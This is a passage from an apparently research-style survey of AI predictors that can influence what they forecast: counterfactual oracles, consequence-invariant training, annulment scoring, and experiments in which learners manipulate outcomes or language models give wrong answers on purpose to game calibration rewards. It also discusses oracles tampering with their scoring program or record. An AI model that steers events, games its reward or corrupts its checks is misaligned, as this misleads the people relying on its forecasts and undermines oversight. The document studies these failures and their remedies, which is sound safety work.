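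A system may also never try the behavior that would score better. A predictor that starts at 40 percent for the bank and tries only nearby forecasts will move down to about 3 percent. It won't discover that 100 percent scores better, because it would have to pass through worse forecasts to get there. Other ways of influencing the outcome can be even harder to find. Training can't reinforce emailing a press office until the system has done it, though a system that already sends emails as part of its research would need a much smaller change in behavior to try it.

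### Training that disregards consequences

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose *consequence-invariant* training, a set of rules meant to keep a predictor's influence on events out of its training signal. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset. Its objective, its updates and the choice among saved versions of the model must not depend on the actual, expected or desired effects of its answers. Developers may add the observed effects of a published forecast to the dataset for a future training run, but they may not use them to decide which current version to keep.

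*AI Safety* (2026) contrasts this with current frontier models, whose predictions it describes as rewarded for their downstream effects. That description is too broad, since learning to predict existing text involves no such reward. It fits the later stages of training better, because training on human feedback, as Bengio and colleagues say, explicitly rewards answers for their effect on the people who rate them.

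The rule removes the second term from the updates and forbids choosing models by live accuracy. It still permits something close to repeated retraining, because each new run can train on outcomes that earlier forecasts helped shape. It also can't prevent competition between firms, which Hudson lists as another way steering can arise.

For the worry that a harmless objective could still produce a dangerous predictor, Bengio and colleagues offer a probability bound:

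chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

They group all possible predictors by their training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any such group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is therefore at most R times C. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, that chance would be at most one in a million. The case for safety depends on both numbers being small, which they argue for but don't measure. They expect R to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and C to be small because training contains no direct signal that favors those errors.

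That reasoning doesn't cover a self-fulfilling forecast of a bank run, where a single answer is enough to cause the run. For these cases, the proposal relies on a separate program that queries the predictor about what would follow from each possible announcement. The program then chooses among the self-consistent announcements by explicit rules that people can inspect. This is better than letting the starting point of training determine the choice, though it requires someone to write the rules.

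If no self-consistent forecast exists, the program can publish the one that comes closest to its own result. In the intensive care unit that is exactly 70 percent, which leaves patients without extra care. A guardrail in the design blocks forecasts likely to do much more harm than publishing none, but it would allow the 70 percent forecast if doctors who see no forecast don't give extra care either.

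## Forecasts that are scored only when the outcome is observed

In the intensive care unit, a score-maximizing predictor withholds the most useful forecast, which is that the patient has a 90 percent risk of dying without extra care. The hospital could get that forecast by rewarding the predictor only for forecasts that nobody reads. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a predictor rewarded this way a *counterfactual oracle*. But when only some forecasts are scored, a predictor may also gain by influencing which ones are scored.

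### How the counterfactual oracle works

A user asks for the value of some measurable quantity F. For a yes-or-no event, F is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The oracle gives an answer o, and a random device then decides what happens to it:

- Usually the designers shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and the user reads the answer afterwards.
- Occasionally an erasure event E occurs, and nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome and pays the oracle S(F, o), where S is a proper scoring rule.

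If I_E is 1 when an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise, the reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

With an erasure probability of ε, the expected reward is

ε × E[S(F, o) | E]

The factor ε shrinks the reward but doesn't change which answer is best, so the oracle does best by maximizing its expected score given an erasure. Nobody reads the answer in that case, so it can't affect F, and the usual proof that an honest forecast maximizes the expected score applies. The best answer is E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. A message that persuaded the user to release the oracle would earn no reward, because the user reads an answer only after the oracle has received a reward of zero.

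Doctors who see no forecast don't give extra care, so the counterfactual oracle forecasts a 90 percent risk. Once the doctors read the forecast and treat the patient, it is 70 percentage points too high, but this error doesn't lower the oracle's score.

Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, restates the design in machine-learning terms. Developers let a model answer live questions, pick a few at random as training examples, and keep the answers to those questions sealed until they compute the loss. The random choice has to come after the model has answered. Paul Christiano proposed much the same procedure in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* to deal with training data that go out of date or contain patterns that don't hold in use. If any live question might become a training example, and the model can't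 predict which ones will, the training questions can't differ noticeably from those whose answers people rely on.

### The twin diagram

Everitt and colleagues represent this design with a *twin diagram*, which contains two copies of the world. In the actual copy, people read the forecast and it can influence the event. In the other copy nobody reads it, and the score comes from the event there:

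actual world: forecast → event

unread world: forecast → score ← event

The forecast affects the actual event, but that event doesn't affect the score. The score depends on the event in the world where no one reads the forecast, which the forecast can't affect. Since the forecast can't influence the score through either event, the oracle has no instrumental control incentive on either.

For any one question, nobody can observe both what happens when the oracle's forecast is read and what happens when it isn't. Occasionally, a forecast is actually erased before anyone reads it, which makes the unread outcome observable. The oracle learns about unread outcomes only from these cases.

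### Answers about a world without the forecast

The oracle's answer can differ from what happens once people read it. Suppose again that the theater has a 30 percent chance of closing if nobody publishes a forecast.

| | Oracle's answer (the outcome if nobody reads it) | Outcome once people read it |
|---|---|---|
| Theater | 30 percent | 32 percent |
| Company | profit of 6 | profit of 7.8 |
| Intensive care patient | 90 percent | 20 percent |

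*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects that the counterfactual question has a false premise. People who ask it already know that they will read the answer, so the answer describes the wrong world whenever their beliefs affect the outcome. The paper instead uses the question of what will happen after someone has read the answer, as Bengio and colleagues do. That question can have several self-consistent answers, which the paper has to deal with, whereas the counterfactual question has only one.

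How much the objection matters depends on what the forecast is for. It matters to an investor in the company, but a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient needs to know the risk without treatment, which the counterfactual oracle gives. Holtman (2021) similarly argues in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that people who ask an oracle to identify future risks want its predictions to fail because someone acted on them.

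Erasing forecasts also harms some patients. If the hospital erased one forecast in a hundred, ten of every thousand such patients would go without extra care, and about seven of those ten would die as a result. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) considers the same trade-off in ordinary medical risk scores. Once doctors act on a score, their treatment distorts the data needed to update it, so the paper proposes a holdout set of patients who get no score. A larger set makes the score more accurate for everyone else but denies its benefits to more people. The paper acknowledges that this looks ethically doubtful, but argues that having no holdout set is often worse, because errors in the score then affect the whole population.

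Learning is also slow. Suppose each erasure moves the theater oracle's forecast a tenth of the way towards the outcome. If the forecast starts at 90 percent, it takes 39 erasures for its average to come within one percentage point of 30 percent. If erasures affect one theater in a hundred, that takes about 3,900 theaters.

### Questions a machine can check

An automatic system has to compute the score, because a person would have to read the answer to compare it with the outcome. Armstrong had to remind entrants in his contest that every question needs an automated check. The check must also measure what the user cares about in the world where the erasure happens. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, an answer about whether a medical treatment will work is informative only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure.

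Users can make a question checkable by committing to a plan in advance. In *Contest*, a funder wants to know which of a million AI safety projects to support. The funder promises that if an erasure hides the oracle's answer, it will pick two teams at random, fund them for a year, and compare them. The oracle then has to predict which team would most consistently beat a random rival. The funder has to keep the promise, because the oracle learns from what the funder does after erasures.

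One entrant proposed a much broader question. The user promises that if the oracle's answer is erased, they will spend a week watching events and then write the most useful message they can to their past self. The oracle's task is to predict that message. The entrant soon saw that a hostile AI that arose during that week could write the message itself, and an accurate oracle would deliver it to the present. If each week's message could quote a prediction of the next week's, such an AI could send its message back from much further in the future. The entrant accepted that users could break these chains by giving up oracles for a while after each erasure, with insurance to cover the cost, but this wouldn't stop a hostile AI that arose within the first week. Another participant replied that the hostile AI would also have to be willing to give something up in its own world to influence another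 one.

This scenario is very speculative, but it shows a limit of the design. Although the counterfactual oracle has no incentive to manipulate its readers, it will still predict text that someone else wrote to manipulate them.

### Erasures inside the model

Holtman moves the erasures from the real world into the oracle's model of it, so no patient has to go without a forecast. The system learns how the world works from observation, then edits its model so that the people in it always see a blank screen. It works out which answer would best predict events in that edited world and displays this answer to the real users.

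The system must predict how people react to a blank screen, but it may have no examples of this. Holtman regards the random erasures in the original design as a kind of exploration that supplies these examples. As a substitute, Holtman suggests using records from times when people received answers to unrelated questions, which told them as little about the current question as a blank screen would. This might work for stock prices, but it's harder to arrange in a hospital. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* warns that patients who received a score but no treatment can't replace a real holdout set.

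### Predictable erasures and leaks

The argument for the counterfactual oracle treats ε as fixed. If the oracle could influence the random device, it could gain by preventing or causing erasures, depending on the scoring rule. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention −(F − o)² as a common proper scoring rule. Under that rule, an honest forecast for the theater earns −0.21 on average after an erasure, while a forecast that people read earns zero, the highest possible reward, so the oracle would gain by preventing erasures. If the designers added 1 to the score, an honest forecast would earn 0.79 on average after an erasure and still zero when people read it, so the oracle would gain by causing erasures.

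An oracle that can predict erasures is also a problem, even if it can't influence them. If the hospital erased forecasts only on Sundays, training would reward accuracy only on Sundays.

Leaks do less damage, at least to simple forecasts like this one. Suppose one in ten erased theater forecasts reaches the donors anyway. The chance of closing after an erasure is then 0.29 + 0.04p, where p is the forecast probability of closing. The best-scoring report is 29.3 percent, which is 0.9 percentage points below the honest report of 30.2 percent. The gap was 33 points when donors read every forecast. But an oracle that could earn a very high reward by getting a persuasive message to someone might still write one, even with only a one in ten chance that it would be read.

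### The program that computes the score

Dai's post claimed that manipulation can't happen if the automatic check is a secure program that simply measures the distance between the oracle's answer and the recorded outcome. In the comments, Alex Turner objected that the program and the record are physical systems that the oracle might influence. He wrote that making them hard to hack raises the same problems as keeping an AI in a box, since designers would still be running a system that looks for ways to hurt them.

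Dai thought the risk was much smaller than with a human reader, and Christiano replied that gradient descent wouldn't optimize for hacking the check. They narrowed the problem to what the trained system is trying to do. It might aim to minimize the true distance between its answer and the outcome, or to minimize whatever number the program computes. Systems with these two aims behave identically as long as no hacking happens in training.

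Dai then noticed that even the system aiming at the true distance could gain by changing the recorded outcome to match its answer. To prevent this, the designers would need a system that acts as if it could not influence the record even when it can. Dai called this a rather unnatural kind of agent and revised the post. The erasure design removes the reward for influencing readers, but the record needs separate protection.

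### Other oracles

Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule against asking a second oracle after an erasure follows from the formula for the best answer. Let E₁ and E₂ be the erasures of the first and second oracles' answers. The user wants E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value of F if nobody reads either answer. The first oracle gets a score only when E₁ occurs, so it reports E(F | E₁), which includes the effect of the second oracle's answer.

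For the theater, the difference is small. The second oracle would forecast a 30 percent chance of closing. Donors would read that forecast and the chance would become 32 percent, so the first oracle forecasts about 32 percent. With a third oracle in reserve, the first would forecast about 32.8 percent. Each extra oracle brings the first oracle's forecast closer to the self-consistent forecast of 33.3 percent. A chain of oracles could matter more for the bank, which has several self-consistent forecasts. If a run had a 65 percent chance without any forecast, a long enough chain would bring the first oracle's forecast close to 90 percent.

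The same thing can happen when separate organizations each run a counterfactual oracle. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes a case in which OpenAI and DeepMind both ask their oracles about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what would happen if its own answer were hidden but people could still read the other's. The post concludes that the pair can settle only on a self-consistent forecast, which is true for the theater, where both would say 33.3 percent, but not in general. In the intensive care unit, one oracle could forecast 90 percent and the other 20 percent, and each would be correct whenever it was scored. If the first forecast is erased, the doctors read 20 percent and give no extra care, so the risk is 90 percent. If the second is erased, they read 90 percent and give extra care, so the risk is 20 percent.

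None of this is steering, because neither oracle's answer can influence the event when that answer is scored. It could become steering if the two run the same program and each reasons that the other's answer will always match its own. They would then choose among forecasts by their effects, as if people always read them. Organizations could prevent all this by coordinating to erase their oracles' answers on the same occasions. A single organization can run into the problem too. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* predicts that users who lose an important answer will ask again in different words, which would reveal the hidden information.

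### Getting a question annulled

In the erasure design a random device decides which forecasts earn a score. In most other arrangements it depends on whether the question resolves, and a predictor may be able to influence that. Suppose a forecasting system with email enters a tournament whose organizers annul ambiguous questions. The system could write to them about an ambiguity in the wording. Whether that would improve its score depends on how the tournament treats annulled questions. Here are three conventions, applied to an event with a 50 percent chance:

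| Convention | If the question resolves | If the organizers annul it | Which is better for the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the Brier loss, with 0 for annulled questions | −0.25 | 0 | Annulment |
| One minus the Brier loss, with 0 for annulled questions | 0.75 | 0 | Resolution |
| Minus the average Brier loss over resolved questions | −0.068 | −0.048 | Annulment |

(The last row assumes that the predictor also has nine resolved questions with honest forecasts of 95 percent.)

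Under the first convention, annulment is better for the predictor than nearly any success in steering the event. A predictor that raises the chance of the event to 95 percent still has an expected score of −0.0475. Annulment, which may take only one email, raises the score to zero, the same as complete control over the outcome would.

Under the second convention, the worst honest forecast still earns 0.75, so the predictor gains by getting every question resolved. If scores are averaged, the predictor gains by hiding only the questions on which it expects a higher loss than its average on the others.

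Adding a constant to the score doesn't change which forecast is best for a given question, but it matters once the predictor can influence which questions are scored. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a related case in which the oracle is meant to pick the most likely of several outcomes and state its probability. If the score is minus the Brier loss, the oracle does better by picking a nearly impossible outcome, because an honest forecast of 1 percent has an expected score of about −0.01, while an honest forecast of 60 percent has −0.24. They therefore require a rule that gives honest forecasts of likelier outcomes a higher expected score. One example is 2oF − o², where o is the stated probability and F is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, an honest forecast of q has an expected score of q².

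### What an annulled question should cost

The simplest fix for the first convention is to assign a loss to annulled questions. A loss of 0.25 is enough to remove the incentive to seek annulment when the predictor makes its forecast, since no honest forecast has a higher expected Brier loss. It may not be enough later. If the predictor forecasts 90 percent and then learns that the chance has dropped to 20 percent, its expected loss rises to 0.65, so annulment would reduce its loss by 0.40.

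A penalty of 1 for annulled questions, equal to the largest possible Brier loss, removes the incentive to seek annulment at any stage. It also makes the first convention equivalent to the second, apart from a constant. The predictor gains 0.75 by getting a question it forecast at 50 percent resolved, even incorrectly, because that forecast has a loss of 0.25 whichever outcome is recorded. Chance annulments would also add noise to training that could easily obscure the small differences between forecasts. For the logarithmic score, no fixed penalty is always enough unless the designers limit how extreme a forecast can be.

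To remove the incentive in both directions, designers must score an annulled question at what the predictor would have expected to score on it. They could estimate this from the predictor's own forecast, p, and assign a penalty of p(1 − p). But a more confident forecast then reduces the penalty, so the predictor gains by overstating its confidence. If one question in ten is annulled, a predictor that believes the probability is 70 percent does best to report 72.5 percent, and one that believes it is 90 percent does best to report 95 percent.

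An independent estimate avoids this. If a trusted forecaster puts the chance at m when the organizers annul the question, they can charge the predictor its expected loss at that probability:

m(1 − p)² + (1 − m)p²

If the trusted forecaster's probability m is right, the predictor expects the same loss whether or not the question is annulled, and honest reporting is still its best strategy. If m is wrong, the predictor again has an incentive to influence whether the question is annulled. For example, a predictor that correctly forecasts 70 percent has an expected loss of 0.21 if the question resolves, but only 0.13 if the organizers annul it and the trusted forecaster's probability is 90 percent. The predictor may also try to influence the trusted forecaster, who must not rely on the predictor's published forecasts.

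Developers who train language models on live questions discard some of them, which can affect what the models learn. Many reinforcement learning methods compare each reward with an average and reinforce answers that score above it, so discarding a question has the same effect as giving it the average reward. If the average covers many different questions, the system can gain by hiding the outcomes of hard ones. There is little to gain if the average covers only repeated attempts at the same question, because a hard question then has a low average too.

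Missing outcomes can distort forecasts even if the predictor has no influence over them. Suppose a tournament asks whether a mine's output will fall, and resolves the question from the mine's annual report. Output falls at half of all mines, but half of the mines with falling output never publish a report, and the organizers annul those questions. Among the questions that resolve, output falls a third of the time. Whatever fixed score an annulled question receives, the predictor does best to forecast 33 percent instead of 50. Like the counterfactual oracle, which reports E(F | E), a predictor scored only on some occasions learns to predict what happens on those occasions. Random erasure would leave the mix of mines unchanged, but a missing report is evidence that output fell.

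Organizers can annul fewer questions by naming a backup source in advance or by keeping a question open until the outcome is known. But a backup source gives a predictor one more record to corrupt, and waiting delays the score.

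## Experiments with trained predictors

A predictor may never learn to manipulate the events it forecasts, even if doing so would improve its score, so researchers have trained predictors to see whether they do. Most of these experiments use small artificial environments in which the researchers decide how a forecast affects the event.

### Two tests for hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues carried out the founding study in 2020. They called any change that an algorithm causes in its own future data *auto-induced distributional shift*. Such a change can be harmless or even welcome, as when a collision warning makes a driver brake and so prevents the predicted collision. The researchers were concerned about learners that could raise their scores by causing unwanted changes. They asked whether a new training method could reveal this incentive to a learner that had previously behaved as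 if it weren't there.

They built two "unit tests", worlds so simple that a learner should act on any incentive its training reveals.

In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers each round, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero and the learner has nothing to observe, so the best honest forecast for each is zero. But if it forecasts above 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. A forecast just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss in the current round and lets the learner predict the first number perfectly in the next. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, doing this every round cuts the total expected loss per round from 2 to about 1.25.

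The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move:

| | It cooperated last round | It defected last round |
|---|---|---|
| It cooperates now | 0 | −1 |
| It defects now | ½ | −½ |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round and lowers the next round's reward by a full point. The learner's training counts only the current reward, so it should defect every time. Krueger and colleagues therefore treat cooperation as a failure. A learner that cooperates accepts a worse score now to make its later rounds easier, as the predictor did when it raised a false alarm about a town's water use.

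Under ordinary training, learners almost never failed either test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, keeping the loss and rewards the same. At regular intervals, they replaced the worst fifth of the learners with copies from the best fifth and randomly adjusted all learners' training settings. With this change, learners often failed, especially in large populations with short intervals between replacements.

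### Why selection favored cooperation

Part of the explanation is that selection can work over a longer period than the learner's own training. Krueger and colleagues tested this by replacing population-based training with an outer learning process that maximized total reward over recent rounds. Cooperation appeared only when that total covered more than one round.

With population-based training, however, cooperation appeared even when selection happened after every round and was based only on that round's reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this was due to a correlation between rounds. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so its current reward tends to come from the better column of the table.

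In a version of their example, an agent benefits from defecting only in its first round of doing so. Five agents all cooperate and earn 0, and then one starts to defect. It earns ½, so selection copies it over one of the others. In the next round the copy earns ½, but the original defector is down to −½. In the round after that, both defectors earn −½ while the three cooperators still earn 0, and selection begins to replace the defectors. If it replaces one agent per round, all five are cooperating again by the sixth round.

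The same correlation can mislead a single learner. Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning to train agents to maximize only the immediate reward. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time. Its reward estimates for the two moves stayed close together because it had mostly seen cooperation follow cooperation and defection follow defection. This failure depended on a hand-picked starting point, which included a made-up record of defecting. Without that kind of start, the agents always learned to defect.

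These tests are good evidence that training each learner on immediate reward doesn't guarantee it will ignore later rounds. They don't show how often developers would encounter the problem.

### A recommender scored on clicks

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. When a reader arrives, a small neural network predicts how likely the reader is to click each article, and the site picks the top article at random, weighted by those probabilities. The reader then clicks an article. Readers who like the top article's subject become more likely to return, and each visit also slightly increases the reader's interest in that subject.

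The network can become more accurate by learning what readers like, but also if the audience shrinks to one type of reader or if each type's interests narrow. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, using matching random seeds. Each trial had 20 networks, which learned from ordinary supervised updates on clicks. In the trials with population-based training, selection also kept the most accurate networks every ten steps.

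With selection, accuracy rose faster, the audience and its interests changed faster, and the interests ended up further from where they began. But with or without selection, the audience typically collapsed to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps, because the simulated readers react to whatever they see. The experiment therefore measures how much selection adds to a drift that the researchers had built in.

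More accurate networks might cause more drift simply because they put more popular articles at the top. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared drift at equal levels of accuracy. Selection was associated with more drift above 60 percent accuracy and less drift below that. They conclude that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive that selection had revealed.

That conclusion is plausible, but a narrow audience is easier to predict, so a mediocre network with a narrow audience can be as accurate as a good network with a varied one. Testing every network on a fresh audience would reveal the difference in skill. The result also held only when the mix of readers started out roughly even and changed faster than the readers' interests did.

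### Moving learners between worlds

Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping* as a remedy. They run several copies of the world and move each learner to a different copy after every round. If a learner accepts a lower score to improve the next round, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, cooperating puts the next learner in the better column, where it can earn ½ by defecting.

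Context swapping reduced failures in both unit tests to nearly the level of ordinary training. It also stopped every Q-learning agent from settling on cooperation. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every round, where up to 20 percent of moves were still cooperative.

Swapping networks between audiences did not work for the recommender. With population-based training, it made no noticeable difference to the drift, and without it, swapping mainly made the networks learn less well. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit the recommender because the audiences grow apart, so a network that has adapted to one audience is wrong for the next.

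Developers of real forecasting systems would face the same difficulty, since they have only one world. They could swap predictors among towns or companies, but these would have to be similar, and events in one could not affect the others. Swapping also addresses only benefits that arrive in later rounds. A predictor whose forecast of a bank run helps cause that run is rewarded before it is swapped.

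### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network as a counterfactual oracle, which learns only from forecasts that nobody reads. The network had one hidden layer of 128 neurons and predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If the forecast was public, each company earned 70 percent of that amount plus 60 percent of the forecast.

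The network's error fell to zero on the erased episodes but not on the public ones. Once the network has learned the unread profit b, it forecasts b, but under the rule for profits, a company with a public forecast of b earns 1.3b, so the squared error is 0.09b². If people ask about all the companies equally often, the squared error averages about 19, so a typical public forecast is too low by 4 or 5.

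The experiment shows that the remedy makes forecasts wrong when people read them. It doesn't show whether a predictor trained without the remedy would manipulate the profit, because Armstrong and O'Rourke didn't train a network on outcomes that followed public forecasts. Their network learned only from episodes in which its forecast couldn't affect the profit.

Even a second network wouldn't have shown whether the predictor was merely copying past results or choosing its forecasts for their effect on profits. Profits in this world have no randomness, so both kinds of predictor would end up making the same error-free forecast. To distinguish them, an experiment needs uncertain events, like the theater closures, for which the self-consistent forecast differs from the best-scoring one.

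### Making predictors compete

Hudson tested a remedy for manipulation by predictors that forecast the outcome of each available action. In the intensive care unit, such a predictor could get a better score by exaggerating a patient's risk under extra care, so that the doctors wouldn't provide it. Hudson uses at least two predictors and gives each one its own score minus the average score of the others, so the adjusted scores add up to zero.

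Suppose one predictor falsely says that a patient has a 95 percent risk of dying with extra care, and another honestly says 20 percent. The doctors go by the more favorable forecast for each option, so they provide the extra care. The dishonest predictor's expected Brier loss is 0.72, which is 0.56 worse than the honest one's 0.16. If both lied, the doctors would withhold the care and the predictors would tie, but either could get 0.56 ahead by telling the truth. Neither can get ahead by making the patient's outcome more predictable, because that would improve both scores equally.

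Hudson's simulation has eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A random neural network sets the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences reads the forecasts and usually picks an action that looks good. The training gradient includes the effect of each forecast on the decision, which ordinary supervised updates leave out. Hudson therefore builds the incentive to manipulate into training, and the experiment tests whether competition between predictors removes it.

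Without competition, the predictor became very accurate about the actions the decision-maker chose. But its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Hudson explains that once the forecast for an action is bad, training pushes the predictor to discourage that action, which keeps the forecast from being corrected.

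Hudson tried two kinds of competition. In one, the predictor competed against a copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In the other, the same network produced two slightly different forecasts because *dropout* randomly switched off different parts of it each time. With either kind, accuracy kept rising for all actions, and the decision-maker was better off. Both differences from training without competition were statistically significant.

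A second experiment started with a predictor that had already learned to manipulate. Hudson compared the two kinds of competition with simply removing the incentive, by cutting the decision out of the gradient:

| Further training | Effect on the manipulative predictor |
|---|---|
| Decision removed from the gradient | Manipulation declines |
| Competition with an identical copy | Nearly the same as removing the incentive |
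| Competition between two differing forecasts | Manipulation declines faster and further, and the decision-maker does better |

The last method did significantly better than removing the incentive, but its advantage over competition with an identical copy wasn't significant. Hudson isn't sure why it worked so well. One possible explanation, given in the December 2024 preprint, is that the decision-maker ended up trying a wider range of actions. Another, given in the version published at the AAAI conference in 2025, is that when two predictors disagree about an action, the more accurate one gains if the decision-maker picks it, so that action gets tested.

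If the second explanation is right, competing predictors still have a stake in the outcome whenever they disagree, both in the simulation and outside it. Suppose one predictor forecasts a takeover at 60 percent and its rival says 50. Under the Brier loss, the first finishes 0.09 ahead if the takeover happens and 0.11 behind if it doesn't. Neither has an incentive to make the takeover more predictable, but the first would gain by helping to bring it about. Hudson's predictors could influence only the choice of action, so the experiment doesn't test this.

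### Language models that answer wrongly on purpose

Reinforcement learning has taught language models to do something close to manipulating the event they forecast, which here is whether their own answer is correct. In this training, a model answers a question and states its confidence that the answer is right. If its only reward is a good Brier score for that confidence, a model that has a chance p of being right and honestly reports p has an expected loss of p(1 − p). It can reduce the loss to zero by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

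Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this by adding 1 to the reward for a correct answer. If C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence, the reward is

C − (c − C)² = 2cC − c²

Damani and colleagues trained a model with the same formula that Armstrong and O'Rourke use for an oracle that chooses which outcome to forecast. In this training, an honest model scores best by giving the answer most likely to be right. On questions that require combining facts from several passages, their model got 62.1 percent right, compared with 63.0 percent for one rewarded only for correct answers. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the other model.

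In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the reward favors wrong answers. The table gives the accuracy of a small model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on a similar set of questions from which the researchers removed some of the passages.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
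|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a correct answer | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| 1 for a correct answer, minus the Brier loss | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| 1 for a correct answer, minus twice the Brier loss | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| 1 for a correct answer, plus the logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Minus the Brier loss | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When twice the Brier loss is subtracted from a reward of 1 for a correct answer, an honest model with probability p of being correct expects to earn p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative when p is below one half. A wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model does better to give up on those questions. With the logarithmic score, it should give up when p is below about 65 percent. The results roughly follow this pattern, since accuracy fell proportionally most on the hard questions. When the Brier loss was the whole reward, the model gave up on almost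 every question. In some runs it eventually answered "Unknown" with a confidence of zero.

The incentive didn't always predict the model's behavior. On one set of math problems, the model trained with twice the Brier loss still got 31.9 percent of the hard ones right, close to the 32.3 percent it got with the plain reward for correctness, even though the Brier loss gave it an incentive to give up on many of them. On another math set, the same reward drove accuracy to almost zero at every level of difficulty. Tan and colleagues leave open what caused the difference.

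Answering wrongly is about the easiest form of steering a model could learn. It takes one word, the model can already do it, and the reward is immediate. Each attempt also has its own outcome, unlike several forecasts of one election, which share one. So when training compares several answers to the same question, wrong answers given with zero confidence stand out with the best scores.

The remedy, a bonus for correct answers, is also specific to this case because it rewards an outcome developers want. Giving a forecaster of bank runs an extra point whenever a run occurred would reward it for causing runs.

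### Language models in simulated markets

Other researchers have put language models in markets where the models' forecasts determine the price. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) tells its agents that their earnings depend on forecasting the price accurately. Once all the agents have submitted forecasts, the program calculates the price from those forecasts. *Machine Spirits* (2026) runs markets of six language-model agents for 50 rounds. In each round, the agents forecast the next round's price, and those forecasts set the current price.

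An agent's forecasts in such a market help determine the price it is forecasting, but a price bubble wouldn't be evidence of steering. If every agent assumed that a rising price would keep rising, their forecasts would push it up even if none of them were trying to. To detect steering, researchers could show the same prices to a second group of agents whose forecasts have no effect, and compare the two groups' forecasts. The agents also learn about the reward for accuracy from their instructions, so their behavior can't show what they would learn from training on live outcomes.

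*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) studies language models trained to predict their own behavior. This training also changes the behavior they are learning to predict. A Gemma model's behavior barely changed, and its self-predictions nearly matched its new behavior after one round. A Llama model's behavior changed more, and its predictions afterwards partly described how it had behaved before training.

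A model could therefore appear to predict its own behavior better only because that behavior had become easier to predict. The paper controls for this with a second predictor that uses the average behavior of other models, without consulting the model being predicted. If that predictor also improves, the model has become more typical, and only the model's improvement beyond that predictor's counts as self-knowledge. Anyone testing a forecasting system could use the same idea by having a fixed outside forecaster predict the same events. This control could miss cases where the system steers events towards outcomes that only it expected.

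None of these experiments measures whether a language model steers real events.

### From small worlds to capable systems

A small simulated world is enough to refute a general claim. The unit tests refute the claim that a learner will never sacrifice its current score for a later one if each update is based only on the present. Simulations also allow comparisons that are impossible in the real world, where nobody can rerun an election with a different forecaster. Krueger and colleagues could run the same news site with and without selection, starting from the same audience.

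The size of an effect in these worlds has little meaning outside them. Armstrong and O'Rourke chose to add 60 percent of a public forecast's value to a company's profit, and Krueger and colleagues chose how quickly readers' interests would change. Other settings would make the errors and the drift larger or smaller.

It is also unclear whether these results overstate or understate the risk from real forecasters. In the first unit test, a learner can steer the outcome by raising one number above 0.5, and it has many rounds to discover this. A real forecaster may have no method that is as easy to find. On the other hand, the small networks have only the experiment's data to learn from. A large language model has been trained on text about press offices, markets and scoring rules, and might work out how to influence an event without first doing so by accident. If only learners above a certain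 level of skill can exploit the incentive, as the recommender results suggest, tests on weak learners would give false reassurance.

Results on remedies need the most caution. Context swapping worked well in both unit tests but failed on a simulated news site that was only slightly more complicated. Competition between predictors has passed its tests in a world with eight actions and eight outcomes, and Hudson suggests testing it next in a more complex environment, preferably with real-world data.

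## Economic models of traders who can affect the event

Prediction markets pay people for accurate forecasts, and some of those people can change the events they bet on. Economists have worked out when changing the event is profitable and how it affects the market's forecast.

### How a market pays a forecaster

An *event contract* pays a fixed sum, here $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the contracts trade at 60 cents, people usually read the price as a 60 percent chance. A trader who thinks the chance is 80 percent expects to make 20 cents on each contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up.

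In some markets, people trade with a program that follows a *market scoring rule*, a design by the economist Robin Hanson. Each trader in turn announces a new probability, and the program pays her for the improvement over the previous one. Under the Brier version, a trader who moves the market's probability from a to b receives

(a − y)² − (b − y)²

where y is the outcome, as in the Brier loss. Moving it from 0.5 to 0.8 earns 0.21 if the event happens and loses 0.39 if it doesn't. Buying 0.6 of a contract at 65 cents would have the same result.

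A trader is therefore an outcome-scored predictor, but the outcome she favors depends on which way she moved the price. A lone predictor that forecasts 80 percent under the Brier loss does better if the event happens. A trader who lowers the price from 90 to 80 percent loses 0.03 if the event happens and gains 0.17 if it doesn't, so she would profit from preventing an event she considers likely.

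### Prices, secrets and outcomes

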